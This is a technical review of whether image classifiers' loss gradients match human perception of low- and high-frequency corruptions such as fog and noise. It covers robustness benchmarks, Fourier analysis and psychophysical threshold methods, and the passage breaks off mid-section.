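# Do vision models' loss gradients match human perception of image corruptions?

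## What is being compared, and where the claim comes from

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "dog", "cat" or "airplane". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) notes that the best of them match or exceed human accuracy on clear photographs. On photographs damaged by fog, blur or camera noise, they often make mistakes that people don't. One way to study this difference is to compute the classifier's loss gradient, a pixel-by-pixel account of which small changes to an image would most increase the classifier's error, and then check whether people notice those changes too, or find the object harder to recognise because of them.

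Two copies of a photograph of a dog on a lawn are damaged in different ways. In one, fog washes out the contrast. In the other, every pixel is slightly brighter or darker at random, as in a picture taken in poor light.

### Loss, gradient and saliency map

For each class the network computes a score. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the loss measures how little probability the correct class received. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss. With $z_i$ for the score of class $i$ and $y$ for the correct class, it is

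$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(z_y)}{\sum_i \exp(z_i)}$$

If the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, and if it gives a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. Training changes the model's internal numbers to lower the loss on example photographs.

To get the loss gradient, one holds those numbers fixed and varies the photograph instead. The gradient has one entry per pixel (three for a colour image), and each entry is the derivative of the loss with respect to that pixel's brightness. A positive entry means that brightening the pixel raises the loss, a negative one that darkening it does. Taken together, the entries point in the direction of small change that raises the loss fastest. For a small change $\delta$ to an image $x$ with gradient $g$,

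$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

A saliency map shows how much each pixel matters to a model's output. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed theirs from the derivative of a class score. They took the absolute value of the derivative and kept the largest value among each pixel's colour channels. The bright pixels on such a map are those where a small change affects the score most. Liu and JaJa (2018), in *Feature Prioritization and Regularization Improve Standard Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness*, used the gradient of the cross-entropy loss instead. The claim about human perception concerns these loss-based maps.

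### Fog, noise and spatial frequency

Spatial frequency measures how finely brightness varies across an image. Its unit is cycles per image, where one cycle is a light band and the dark band next to it. For a person looking at a screen, vision scientists count cycles per degree of visual angle, because stepping back fits more cycles into each degree. The dog's pale body against the darker lawn is a low-frequency pattern, while its whiskers and fur are high-frequency ones.

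The two damaged copies differ in the same respect. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) subtracted clean images from corrupted ones and examined the frequencies of the difference. For fog and contrast loss, the energy was mainly in low frequencies. For Gaussian noise, the random brightening and darkening in the dog's second copy, the energy was spread evenly over all frequencies. Gaussian noise is a high-frequency corruption only relative to ordinary photographs, which have most of their energy in low frequencies.

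### Two kinds of robustness

"Robust" has two senses in this literature, and Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, gave both a formula. Corruption robustness is average accuracy under damage that nobody chose with the model in mind:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[P(f(c(x)) = y)\big]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier and $c$ a corruption drawn from a set $C$, ideally as often as it occurs in the world. Adversarial robustness is accuracy in the worst case, under small changes tailored to fool this particular classifier:

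$$\min_{\|\delta\| < b} P(f(x+\delta) = y)$$

where $b$ is a small limit on the size of the change.

An attacker who may alter each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ can push every pixel in whichever direction raises the loss. By the approximation above, the loss then rises by $\varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|$, so the gradient determines how much damage a very small attack can do. The pixel changes caused by fog don't depend on the gradient. Their effect on the loss, $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$, may be large, negligible or negative, and dense fog changes the picture so much that the approximation may fail.

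Adversarial training is the common way to make a model adversarially robust. At each step, an algorithm searches for the small change to a training image that most raises the loss, and the network then learns from the altered image. A standard model learns only from ordinary images. In 2019, Yin and colleagues tested both kinds of model on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small corrupted photographs. They found that adversarial training raised accuracy under shot noise (the grain that comes from counting individual particles of light) from 68% to 83%, but lowered accuracy under fog from 90% to 73%. Some of the drop under fog is not specific to fog, since accuracy on clean images also fell, from 96% to 87%, but the drop under fog was about twice as large.

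*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reached the same general conclusion, that more adversarial robustness does not imply more corruption robustness. The trade-off between noise and fog can be avoided, though. In the 2019 experiments, a model trained on a varied mixture of image transformations beat the standard model on both, with 78% accuracy under shot noise and 95% under fog. Accuracy is only part of a comparison with people. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, which included recent vision-language models, found that no model's errors on degraded images came close to matching people's errors as well as people's errors match each other's.

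### The claim of 2018

The idea that gradients might match human perception comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They inspected gradient maps of uncorrupted images and wrote that the loss gradients of adversarially trained models "align well with human perception". They called their experiments "only exploratory".

They also had an argument for expecting the result. People still recognize a dog when its pixels shift imperceptibly. Adversarial training makes a model insensitive to such shifts, so the model should resemble human vision in this respect. The argument is sensible, but it covers only changes that people don't notice, so it gives no reason to expect agreement about fog, which people can see and which can hide the dog completely.

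The claim has been repeated without enough evidence to support it. A 2020 review, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, repeated it while noting that an in-depth study of robust models and human cognition was still missing. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, October 2026) still listed "perceptually aligned" maps among the known effects of adversarial training. In a study for *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision judged whether maps from standard and adversarially trained models gave them enough information and whether they trusted the maps. The study measured viewers' opinions of the maps, which can be favorable even when the maps don't match anything in the viewers' own perception.

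Some explanations of the cleaner maps do not involve human vision. Lunk and colleagues prove that, for two-layer networks, adversarial training with a per-pixel limit favours classifiers with a small $\sum_i |g_i|$, the same sum that governs the attacker's gain. Such penalties tend to push many entries to zero, which leaves a sparse map. Yin and colleagues had earlier suggested that adversarial training may also shift the gradient towards low frequencies, and smooth patterns look more meaningful to people than grainy ones.

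### Three meanings of alignment

In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) complained that earlier papers had used the term "perceptually aligned gradients" for several different phenomena: gradients that highlight relevant features, gradients that can guide the synthesis of new images, and averaged gradients that look sharper than raw ones. None of these concerns which changes to an image a person would notice.

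One claim is that the gradient is largest in the regions people use. Testing this requires a human importance map, which records the parts of an image that people mark or rely on when they recognise the object. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) took such maps from an online game in which players reveal the most informative parts of a picture. They compared these maps with the gradient maps of 84 models. In pictures of animals, people chose parts of the face. The best model's agreement with people was 38% of the agreement between one group of people and another.

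Another is that the gradient looks like a meaningful object. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, changed a picture step by step in the direction that raised a model's score for a target class. The picture came to resemble the target when the model was adversarially trained, but only grew grainier with a standard model. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, called this "a qualitative trait" and judged it by eye. Srinivas and colleagues later measured it by similarity to the gradients of an image-generating model, without using human responses.

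The remaining idea is that the loss rises fastest for the changes people find most visible, or most harmful to recognition. *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (2017) describes a test for visibility, which uses a model of vision to compute the image changes that should be most and least noticeable among all changes of equal size, then measures how well people detect them. A visible change doesn't always harm recognition, since a thin haze over a photo of a dog is obvious but leaves the dog easy to name. The term "perceptual alignment" also has a different meaning outside work on gradients. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025), it is the correlation between people's ratings of distorted images and the distances between a network's internal responses to the same images.

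The dog shows how these ideas come apart. Suppose a model's gradient is large on the dog's face and close to zero everywhere else, so that it picks out the region people use. Now look at four neighbouring pixels on the muzzle, with two possible sets of gradient entries:

| | Gradient entries | Saliency map | Loss change under haze (+0.1 on every pixel) | Loss change under fine ripple (+0.1, −0.1, +0.1, −0.1) |
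|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth gradient | +1, +1, +1, +1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Alternating gradient | +1, −1, +1, −1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | +0.4 |

The saliency maps are identical because they ignore the sign. But haze hurts only the model with the smooth gradient, and the ripple hurts only the model with the alternating gradient. A person a few steps from the picture would see the haze and could easily miss the ripple. So the alternating gradient falls where people look but points to damage they barely see. Plotted with its signs, it looks like a fine checkerboard, not a dog. The two models differ in their gradient spectrum, the share of the gradient's power in each band of spatial frequency, and a map of sizes alone can hide that difference.

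A gradient can also look like a dog but miss what people rely on. For example, it might trace the whole outline but be faint on the face. There is some evidence of such a mismatch in real models. In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) attacked models by following their gradients for a few steps. They found that attacks on adversarially trained models, whose gradients are supposed to look meaningful, altered the background at least as much as the object.

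A model and a viewer can also agree on which corruption does more damage while disagreeing on which parts of the image matter. If the gradient varies slowly across the lawn and is weak on the dog, fog may raise the loss more than noise of equal energy. If fog also hinders people more than that noise, the model and the viewer would rank the two corruptions the same way, even though the gradient map has no clear shape and highlights the wrong place. Linsley and colleagues found a related case in large vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. Successful attacks on these networks could be visible but rarely altered the features people use.

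These properties may still change together in practice. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) call human alignment "a multidimensional property" and use separate benchmarks to test how well models match people in their sensitivity to distortions and their use of image regions. They trained one type of network both to classify images and to model what images look like, varying the balance between the two goals. On each benchmark, some mixture of the goals did better than either alone. However, their distortion test doesn't use loss gradients, so it doesn't show whether a gradient that falls on the right regions also points to the damage people notice.

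### Why the answer matters

Liu and JaJa suggested in 2018 that alignment with human vision "can be used to evaluate the robustness of a model". Testing robustness to corruptions directly requires many images. Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark applies 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity to each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which produces 3.75 million images, and the result covers only those corruptions. A loss gradient takes one backward pass through the network per clean photograph. If gradients matched human perception, and if a match implied robustness, an engineer could judge a model's robustness from its gradients without testing every corruption.

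Part of that saving is available without studying human perception. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) defines two corruptions as overlapping when models that withstand one tend to withstand the other, and testers can use these overlaps to choose a smaller set. Gradients would have to offer more, such as helping testers find damage that nobody has thought to test. Ganz and colleagues report that training for aligned gradients improved resistance to adversarial attacks, but that kind of robustness is of limited use to someone whose camera has to recognize objects in fog.

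## Making low- and high-frequency corruptions that can be compared

Fog and camera noise differ in more than spatial frequency. Fog also lowers contrast, strong noise pushes pixels to pure black or white, and both vary in strength. To learn whether frequency itself affects a model or a person, an experimenter has to vary the frequency of the corruption and keep everything else as constant as possible.

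### Images as sums of waves

The two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of striped waves. Each wave has a frequency, an orientation, an amplitude (how strongly its light and dark stripes differ) and a phase (where the light stripes fall). For a greyscale image $x$ of $N$ by $N$ pixels,

$$F(u,v)=\sum_{m=0}^{N-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x(m,n)\,e^{-2\pi i(um+vn)/N}$$

Here $u$ and $v$ count the cycles that fit down and across the image, and $\sqrt{u^2+v^2}$ is the wave's frequency in cycles per image. $F(u,v)$ is a complex number whose magnitude gives the wave's amplitude and whose angle gives its phase. An inverse transform turns the waves back into pixels without loss. The sum of the squared amplitudes equals the sum of the squared pixel values, apart from a constant factor, so we can calculate what share of an image, or of a change to an image, lies in each frequency band.

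A wave needs at least two pixels per cycle, one light and one dark. ImageNet classifiers usually take images 224 pixels wide, so a row can hold at most 112 cycles. A CIFAR-10 image, at 32 pixels wide, can hold at most 16, so its highest frequency is fairly low by ImageNet standards.

### Four ways to build a test image

The simplest corruption is a single added wave. Yin and colleagues computed $X + r v U$, where $X$ is the photograph, $U$ is a wave of unit energy, $v$ sets the wave's strength and $r$ is randomly $+1$ or $-1$. Adding the wave removes nothing from the photograph, and all the added energy is at one frequency. But the wave looks like regular stripes, which are rare in real photographs.

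Band-limited noise looks more natural. The experimenter generates random noise, removes every wave outside the chosen band and rescales the rest to a set energy. Adding this noise also leaves the photograph in place but hides its detail in that band. The bands are usually one octave wide, so the top frequency is double the bottom one. An octave from 56 to 112 cycles per image contains about four times as many waves as one from 28 to 56, so if both bands get the same total energy, each wave in the upper band is weaker.

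Filtering deletes a band of frequencies from the photograph. Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, multiplied the transform by a mask of ones and zeros, then inverted the result. A low-pass mask keeps the coarse pattern and a high-pass mask keeps the fine detail. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet models on heavily filtered pictures. Accuracy stayed above 30% when the pictures looked like globs of colour, and reached 50% on fine detail that is nearly invisible to people. Because these models were trained on filtered pictures, their accuracy indicates how much information each band contains. A model trained on unfiltered pictures may use much less of it.

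Phase scrambling keeps the amplitudes in a band but moves the stripes to random positions, so that they no longer line up into edges. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, who used such pictures for training, blended the original phase $\phi$ with a random phase $\phi_r$:

$$\phi' = \angle\big(M e^{i\phi} + (1-M)\,e^{i\phi_r}\big)$$

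The phase survives where the mask $M$ is 1 and is random where it is 0. In *Non-Iterative Phase Retrieval With Cascaded Neural Networks* (2021), random phases at all frequencies destroyed a picture completely, while random amplitudes left it recognisable behind cloud-like blotches. Scrambling a wave's phase removes the wave and adds another of equal amplitude in a random position, so on average the change has twice the energy of deleting the wave.

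### Where the common corruptions fall

ImageNet-C, the benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich, imitates damage that cameras, weather and file formats cause. To place its corruptions by frequency, Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, computed what share of the change to each image passed a high-pass filter. Blur fell on the high-frequency side with noise, and frost and brightness on the low-frequency side with fog and contrast loss. The software library YAMLE contains an adapted copy of the benchmark's code, which gives the exact recipes:

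| Corruption | Recipe for large images, mildest to severest | Where the change lies |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Adds random values with a standard deviation of 0.08 to 0.38 (black is 0, white is 1) | Evenly across all frequencies |
| Gaussian blur | Averages neighbouring pixels, with a spread of 1 to 6 pixels | Middle and high frequencies |
| Fog | Adds a coarse random cloud, then rescales the picture | Mainly low frequencies |
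| Contrast loss | Shrinks each pixel's distance from the mean to between 40% and 5% | Same spectrum as the photograph, so mainly low |
| JPEG | Saves the picture at quality 25 down to 7 | High frequencies, relative to a clean photograph |

The label "low-frequency" is misleading for contrast loss. The recipe weakens every wave by the same proportion, so the dog's whiskers fade as much as its body. Most of the change is at low frequencies only because most of the photograph's variation is there. Fog also weakens the photograph equally at every frequency, because its recipe adds a cloud of strength $c$ and then multiplies everything by $m/(m+c)$, where $m$ is the brightest value in the picture. At the mildest setting $c$ is 1.5, so a picture that contains white ($m = 1$) keeps 40% of its contrast, the same as under the mildest contrast loss.

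Blur is harder to place. Saikia and colleagues group it with noise, while *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (2021) puts it in a middle group. Blur can only remove energy that a photograph already has. It barely affects low frequencies, and the photograph has little energy to lose at the highest ones, so much of the change falls in between. Noise adds energy at the highest frequencies, often far more than the photograph had. It also leaves fine details such as a whisker in the picture, and an observer can recover some of the whisker by averaging along its length. Averaging doesn't help with a blurred whisker because it adds more blur.

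This difference affects models' accuracy. In Yin and colleagues' ImageNet tests, a model with a low-pass filter in front scored 60% under frosted-glass blur, against 42% for the standard model, but only 49% against 45% under Gaussian noise. The blur removes fine detail that the filter had already removed, whereas noise also affects the coarse frequencies that the filter lets through. Training on noisy pictures helped more under noise, where accuracy rose to 70%, than under the blur, where it rose to 52%. Even corruptions with similar spectra are not interchangeable. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos and colleagues, 2018) found that training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did not protect networks against uniform noise, nor did training on uniform noise protect them against salt-and-pepper noise.

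### Matching the strength

If fog hurts a model more than noise does, the model may be sensitive to low frequencies, or the fog may just have been thicker. To tell which, the experimenter needs a rule for when two corruptions are equally strong.

The easiest way to match corruptions is to give them equal pixel energy, meaning the same sum of squared pixel changes. This also suits work with gradients, since the loss gradient is the direction that raises the loss fastest among small changes of equal energy. But people see some frequencies better than others. Matching by visibility corrects for this by setting each corruption to the same multiple of its detection threshold, the smallest amount a person can reliably see. A third option is to strengthen each corruption until accuracy falls to the same level, such as 50%.

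The choice can reverse the result. In an invented example, a person can detect a coarse pattern when the root-mean-square change in brightness is 0.01, but fine grain only when it is 0.04.

| Rule | Coarse pattern | Fine grain | Which looks worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal energy | Strength 0.04, model accuracy 70% | Strength 0.04, model accuracy 80% | Coarse, for the model |
| Equal visibility (twice threshold) | Strength 0.02, model accuracy 85% | Strength 0.08, model accuracy 50% | Fine, for the model |
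| Equal model accuracy (70%) | Strength 0.04, 4 times threshold | Strength 0.05, 1.25 times threshold | Coarse, for the person |

The model and the person are the same in every row. Under the last rule, the experimenter sets the strengths so that the model is equally accurate on both corruptions, which leaves only the person's response to compare.

Which of two benchmark corruptions is stronger can depend on the measure used. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, measured ImageNet-C-style corruptions in several ways. At the mildest level, fog's squared pixel error was about seven times that of Gaussian noise (13.9 against 22.3 decibels of signal-to-noise ratio, where lower is worse). By LPIPS, a learned estimate of perceptual difference, noise was the stronger corruption, at 0.329 against 0.206. Matching pixel error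 would pair the mildest fog with noise between levels 3 and 4, while matching LPIPS would pair the mildest noise with fog between levels 3 and 4. LPIPS is computed by a network, so it can't replace thresholds measured in people.

Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for difficulty afterwards, dividing a model's error on each corruption by the error of AlexNet, an older network. This allows a fair average across corruptions, but the worse AlexNet does in fog, the less a newer model's errors in fog count. Equal energy is the better starting point for comparing gradients with people, provided the experimenter also measures how visible each corruption is.

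### Clipping, contrast and viewing distance

Software clips any pixel value that noise pushes below black or above white. At the most severe noise setting, this affects about a fifth of mid-grey pixels and half of pure white ones. Without clipping, that setting would give a signal-to-noise ratio of 8.4 decibels. Becker and colleagues measured 10.6, which means that clipping removed roughly 40% of the noise energy. Clipping also adds low-frequency damage, because noise can then only darken white areas and lighten black ones, by about 0.15 on average at this setting.

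Lowering a photograph's contrast first leaves room for the noise within the range of pixel values. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) converted photographs to greyscale and cut their contrast to 20% before adding noise in octave bands. But low contrast is itself a corruption. When the researchers didn't rescale the pixel values to those of ordinary training images, only 20 of their 76 networks exceeded 50% accuracy even without noise. Saving the pictures can also add a corruption, as in ImageNet-C, which stores them as lightly compressed JPEGs. Yin and colleagues avoided this on ImageNet by corrupting the pictures in memory.

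For a human viewer, the frequency that counts is in cycles per degree. A picture of width $w$ at distance $d$ spans an angle

$$\theta = 2\arctan\frac{w}{2d}$$

and dividing cycles per image by $\theta$ in degrees gives cycles per degree. A picture 10 cm wide at 57 cm spans about 10 degrees, so a band of 28 to 56 cycles per image becomes 2.8 to 5.6 cycles per degree. At 114 cm the same band becomes 5.6 to 11.2. The model receives identical pixels in both cases, but the person may find the grain much harder to see from farther away. A match by visibility therefore holds only for the distance at which someone measured it.

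### Yin and colleagues' frequency tests

In 2019 Yin and colleagues mapped image classifiers' errors on what they called a Fourier heat map. For each frequency and orientation, they added a single wave to many test pictures and plotted the error rate as one point on a grid, with low frequencies at the centre. Within each dataset, all waves had equal energy, equivalent to a root-mean-square change of 0.125 per pixel on CIFAR-10 and 0.07 on ImageNet. These changes are much larger than the tiny ones the gradient spectrum describes, and the study did not test people.

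The standard CIFAR-10 model made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training on pictures with added Gaussian noise both greatly reduced errors at high frequencies but raised them at the lowest. With noise confined to a narrow low-frequency band, the standard model had less than half the error rate of either of the other two models.

Noise training showed the same trade-off on common corruptions as adversarial training, mostly with larger effects. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 54% to 83% under impulse noise and from 80% to 91% under JPEG compression, but lowered accuracy from 90% to 72% under fog and from 82% to 57% under contrast loss. On ImageNet, it lowered accuracy from 57% to 47% under fog and from 44% to 36% under contrast loss.

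Training on one corruption doesn't always help with another that has a similar spectrum. Yin and colleagues trained a model on noise with fog's spectrum, and its accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74% to 46%, even though it became more robust to low-frequency waves. They suggested that a model can't easily learn to ignore low frequencies, because photographs carry so much of their information there. Judging by the recipe for fog, another reason may be that real fog weakens the photograph's own contrast, while added noise does not. Consistent with this, Saikia and colleagues later found that fine-tuning a model on pictures with altered contrast improved it under fog, frost and brightness changes with no loss on clean pictures.

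Yin and colleagues also tested the belief that adversarial changes are high-frequency, which had inspired several failed defences based on JPEG compression. They attacked each model by following its loss gradient for several steps, then measured the frequencies of the changes that succeeded. The energy was spread evenly over all frequencies for the standard model and concentrated at low ones for the adversarially trained model, so removing fine detail still leaves frequencies that an attacker can use. Bernhard and colleagues confirmed the even spread on CIFAR-10 and found that the benefit of steering a model towards coarse information depends on the data. It gave up to 41% accuracy under attack on photographs of house numbers and none on CIFAR-10. In 2026 Shao and colleagues found that attacks on ImageNet-trained networks had more power at higher frequencies. Part of that rise may come from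 adding up power over all orientations, since higher frequencies have more waves to add.

Later work has also found a trade-off between fog and noise. *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers* (2022) added a penalty during adversarial training to reduce reliance on fine detail, which it did, and accuracy rose under noise but fell under fog and contrast loss. *FastDINOv2* (2025) changed how a model that learns without labels is trained, and reports fewer errors in most bands of the heat map but more in the mid-to-high range. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) averages the drop in performance over the whole map to get one score per model. Only about one in sixteen points on the map lies in the lowest quarter of the frequency range, so a model could score well and still fail in fog.

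How much fog lowers accuracy also depends on the task. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify textures such as tissue samples and fabrics. Even mild fog cut accuracy by as much as 70%, while a network trained the same way on CIFAR-10 lost almost no accuracy.

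## Measuring how people respond to corrupted images

As a corruption gets stronger, people usually notice it well before it stops them from naming the object. An experimenter comparing a classifier with people therefore has to decide whether to measure how well people detect the corruption or how well they recognize the object, and each requires a different procedure.

### Detection thresholds

The standard procedure for measuring visibility is two-alternative forced choice. On each trial, a person sees two copies of the dog photograph, side by side or one after the other, and has to pick the one with a little grain added, guessing if necessary. Someone who can't see the grain will be right half the time. Forcing a choice matters because people differ in caution. A cautious person would answer "no" to "Do you see any grain?" more often than a bold person with equally good eyes, and would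 therefore appear to have a higher threshold.

A staircase sets the strength of the grain from trial to trial. In a common version, the computer weakens the grain after two correct answers in a row and strengthens it after every mistake. The strength stops drifting where the two moves are equally likely, which fixes the probability $p$ of a correct answer:

$$p^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad p \approx 0.71$$

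The experimenter uses the average strength at which the staircase changed direction as the detection threshold. Most trials fall near the threshold, so the method needs fewer trials than testing every possible strength.

### Recognition thresholds

To measure how much a corruption harms recognition, the experimenter asks people to name the object in each image, usually by choosing from a fixed list. With 16 categories, guessing gives an accuracy of about 6%. The recognition threshold is the strength of corruption at which accuracy falls to a set level, often 50%. A person who has recognised the object in a photograph will recognise it again under heavier corruption, so each person normally sees a photograph only once. The experimenter therefore tests different strengths on different photographs.

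Viewing time affects how well people recognize corrupted images. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed people each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern. The short exposure and the noise limit feedback from later stages of the visual system to earlier ones, and many image classifiers have no such feedback. When people have no time limit, they can move their eyes around the picture and reason about what they see, so they can often recognize more heavily corrupted images.

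An experimenter can also find a threshold for each picture. Parde, Zhao and Tong (2026), in *Better Models Through Worse Images*, started each of 800 pictures with extreme blur or noise and gradually made it clearer until the participant identified its category. Twenty people took part in each condition. The researchers compared these thresholds with those of two older networks, AlexNet and VGG-19. Training the networks on any kind of degraded picture brought their thresholds closer to the human ones, and training on noise brought them closest.

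### Quality ratings

In image-quality research, people look at a corrupted picture, often next to the original, and rate it on a scale such as 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). Ratings are useful for strong corruptions, which everyone would detect. But they mix how visible the damage is with how much people dislike it. A picture of a dog with regular stripes across it might get a terrible rating even though the dog is still easy to name.

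### Which response a loss could match

A classifier's loss depends only on the probability that the model gives to the correct class, so the human response it could be expected to match is recognition. Ordinary training doesn't reward a classifier for detecting haze that leaves a dog recognisable, even if people rate the picture badly. Detection thresholds provide a one-sided test, because a human-like model's loss should not rise when people can't see a change. They are the natural measure for models that predict visibility, including those used to compute eigen-distortions.

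The loss gradient describes the effect of very small changes to an image, but such changes hardly affect how accurately people recognize it. Across 14 corruptions, Shen and colleagues found that people's accuracy fell slowly at first and dropped quickly only after a turning point. The human accuracy curve therefore has little slope near the clean image to compare with the gradient.

An experimenter can still compare the model with people across frequencies by checking whether the gradient is strongest in the bands where the least noise stops people from naming the object. This comparison assumes that the model's response to tiny changes predicts its response to large ones. Measuring the model's own recognition thresholds would test that assumption.

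### Human contrast sensitivity

To find out how visibility depends on frequency, vision scientists measure detection thresholds for striped patches on a plain grey background. With $L_{\max}$ and $L_{\min}$ for the luminance of the lightest and darkest stripes, the contrast of the stripes is

$$C = \frac{L_{\max}-L_{\min}}{L_{\max}+L_{\min}}$$

and sensitivity at frequency $f$ is the inverse of the threshold contrast:

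$$S(f) = \frac{1}{C_{\text{threshold}}(f)}$$

If the lowest contrast at which a person can detect stripes of a given spatial frequency is 0.005, their sensitivity $S$ at that frequency is 200. The contrast sensitivity function gives $S$ at each frequency.

For black-and-white patterns, the sensitivity curve is an arch. In *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*, Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025) put its peak between 2 and 4 cycles per degree, depending on luminance and other conditions. Sensitivity drops at high frequencies because the eye's optics blur fine stripes. It drops at low frequencies because neighbouring cells in the visual system inhibit each other, which reduces the effect of gradual changes in lighting. On a typical monitor with 60 pixels per degree, a picture 224 pixels wide spans 3.7 degrees, so the peak falls at about 7 to 15 cycles per image.

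The arch changes shape when people see the picture only briefly. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) write in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* that the peak moves to lower frequencies, and that at 200 milliseconds a simple blur describes human sensitivity fairly well. Thresholds measured with long viewing therefore don't apply directly to experiments in which people name briefly shown images.

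The function also applies only to barely visible patterns. In a 1975 experiment that Cai and colleagues reused, people adjusted the contrast of one set of stripes until it looked as strong as another set of a different frequency. At low contrast their settings followed the arch, but at high contrast they gave both sets nearly the same physical contrast at every frequency. An experimenter who uses the function to weight thick fog and heavy grain would therefore misjudge how strong they look.

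### How vision models compare

Cai and colleagues tested 45 vision encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers called features. They gave each encoder a plain grey picture and a faintly patterned one, with features $F_R$ and $F_T$, and measured the angle between the two lists:

$$S_{ac} = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\frac{F_T\cdot F_R}{\|F_T\|\,\|F_R\|}$$

If an encoder had human sensitivity, patterns at the human threshold would produce the same angle at every frequency, and the angle would grow with contrast. The researchers tested contrasts from half to twice the human threshold and computed the rank correlation between the angle and the contrast as a multiple of that threshold, which would be 1 for a perfect match.

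For striped patches of different frequencies, the best encoder scored 0.59. Raw pixel values, with no encoder, scored 0.47, and only nine encoders did better. High scores are hard to get on this scale, since even ColorVideoVDP, a quality measure with an explicit model of human contrast vision, scored 0.55. On band-limited noise, though, ColorVideoVDP scored 0.78 and the best encoder scored 0.66.

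Encoders did much better on masking, the loss of visibility when one pattern appears on top of another. Versions of DINOv2, an encoder that learns from unlabelled pictures, scored up to 0.95 against a striped background and 0.98 against a noisy one, compared with 0.51 and 0.67 for raw pixels. Masking is closer to what happens in a corrupted photograph, where grain appears on top of textures such as fur and grass. The researchers suggest that photographs contain many overlapping patterns but few faint patterns on plain backgrounds, so training teaches encoders more about masking. Since the test used feature angles, it measures how strongly an encoder responds to a pattern, which may differ from how much the pattern raises a classifier's loss.

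Multimodal language models, which take pictures and text and reply in text, can answer the detection question in words. Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, showed eight open models noise patterns of varying frequency and contrast and asked whether the image contained a pattern. To the share of yes answers at each contrast $c$ they fitted a Weibull curve,

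$$P(c) = 1 - e^{-(c/\alpha)^{\beta}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the position of the curve and $\beta$ its steepness. The threshold is the contrast at which $P$ reaches one half.

No model matched both the shape and the height of the human curve. Qwen2.5-VL-3B came closest in shape, with a correlation of 0.86, but tied for the largest error in absolute sensitivity. LLaVA-1.5-7B had the smallest error but a correlation of only 0.54. Most models were less sensitive than people at low frequencies.

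The numbers are approximate. Because the models answered yes or no, the thresholds partly reflect each model's bias toward answering yes, and some models' answers, especially those of the InternVL 2.5 family, changed with the wording of the question. The contrasts also rose in steps of about 0.005, so the test could hardly measure a sensitivity above 200. Cai and colleagues had avoided this limit by feeding their encoders unrounded pixel values, because the rounding in ordinary 8-bit images is often larger than a human threshold.

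Hernández-Cámara and colleagues also tested how noise affects the accuracy of two of the models, InternVL3-2B and InternVL3-8B. They added noise to photographs one frequency band at a time, with equal pixel energy in each band. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the bands where the model was most sensitive to contrast.

### The human channel

In people too, noise harms object recognition more at some spatial frequencies than at others. Critical band masking, a method from hearing research, can measure this difference. If noise in one frequency band stops people from recognising objects and equally strong noise in another doesn't, people must rely more on the first band.

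In 2023, Subramanian and colleagues applied the method to 14 people and 76 networks, using 1,100 low-contrast greyscale ImageNet photographs in 16 categories. They added noise in seven one-octave bands, centred on 1.75, 3.5, 7, 14, 28, 56 and 112 cycles per image. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.16, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The seven bands at four noise levels, plus a noise-free condition, made 29 conditions. The participants worked online with no time limit and classified each picture by clicking one of 16 category buttons. The networks classified the same pictures.

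For each band, the researchers found the noise level at which accuracy fell to 50% and gave it a score from 0 to 4:

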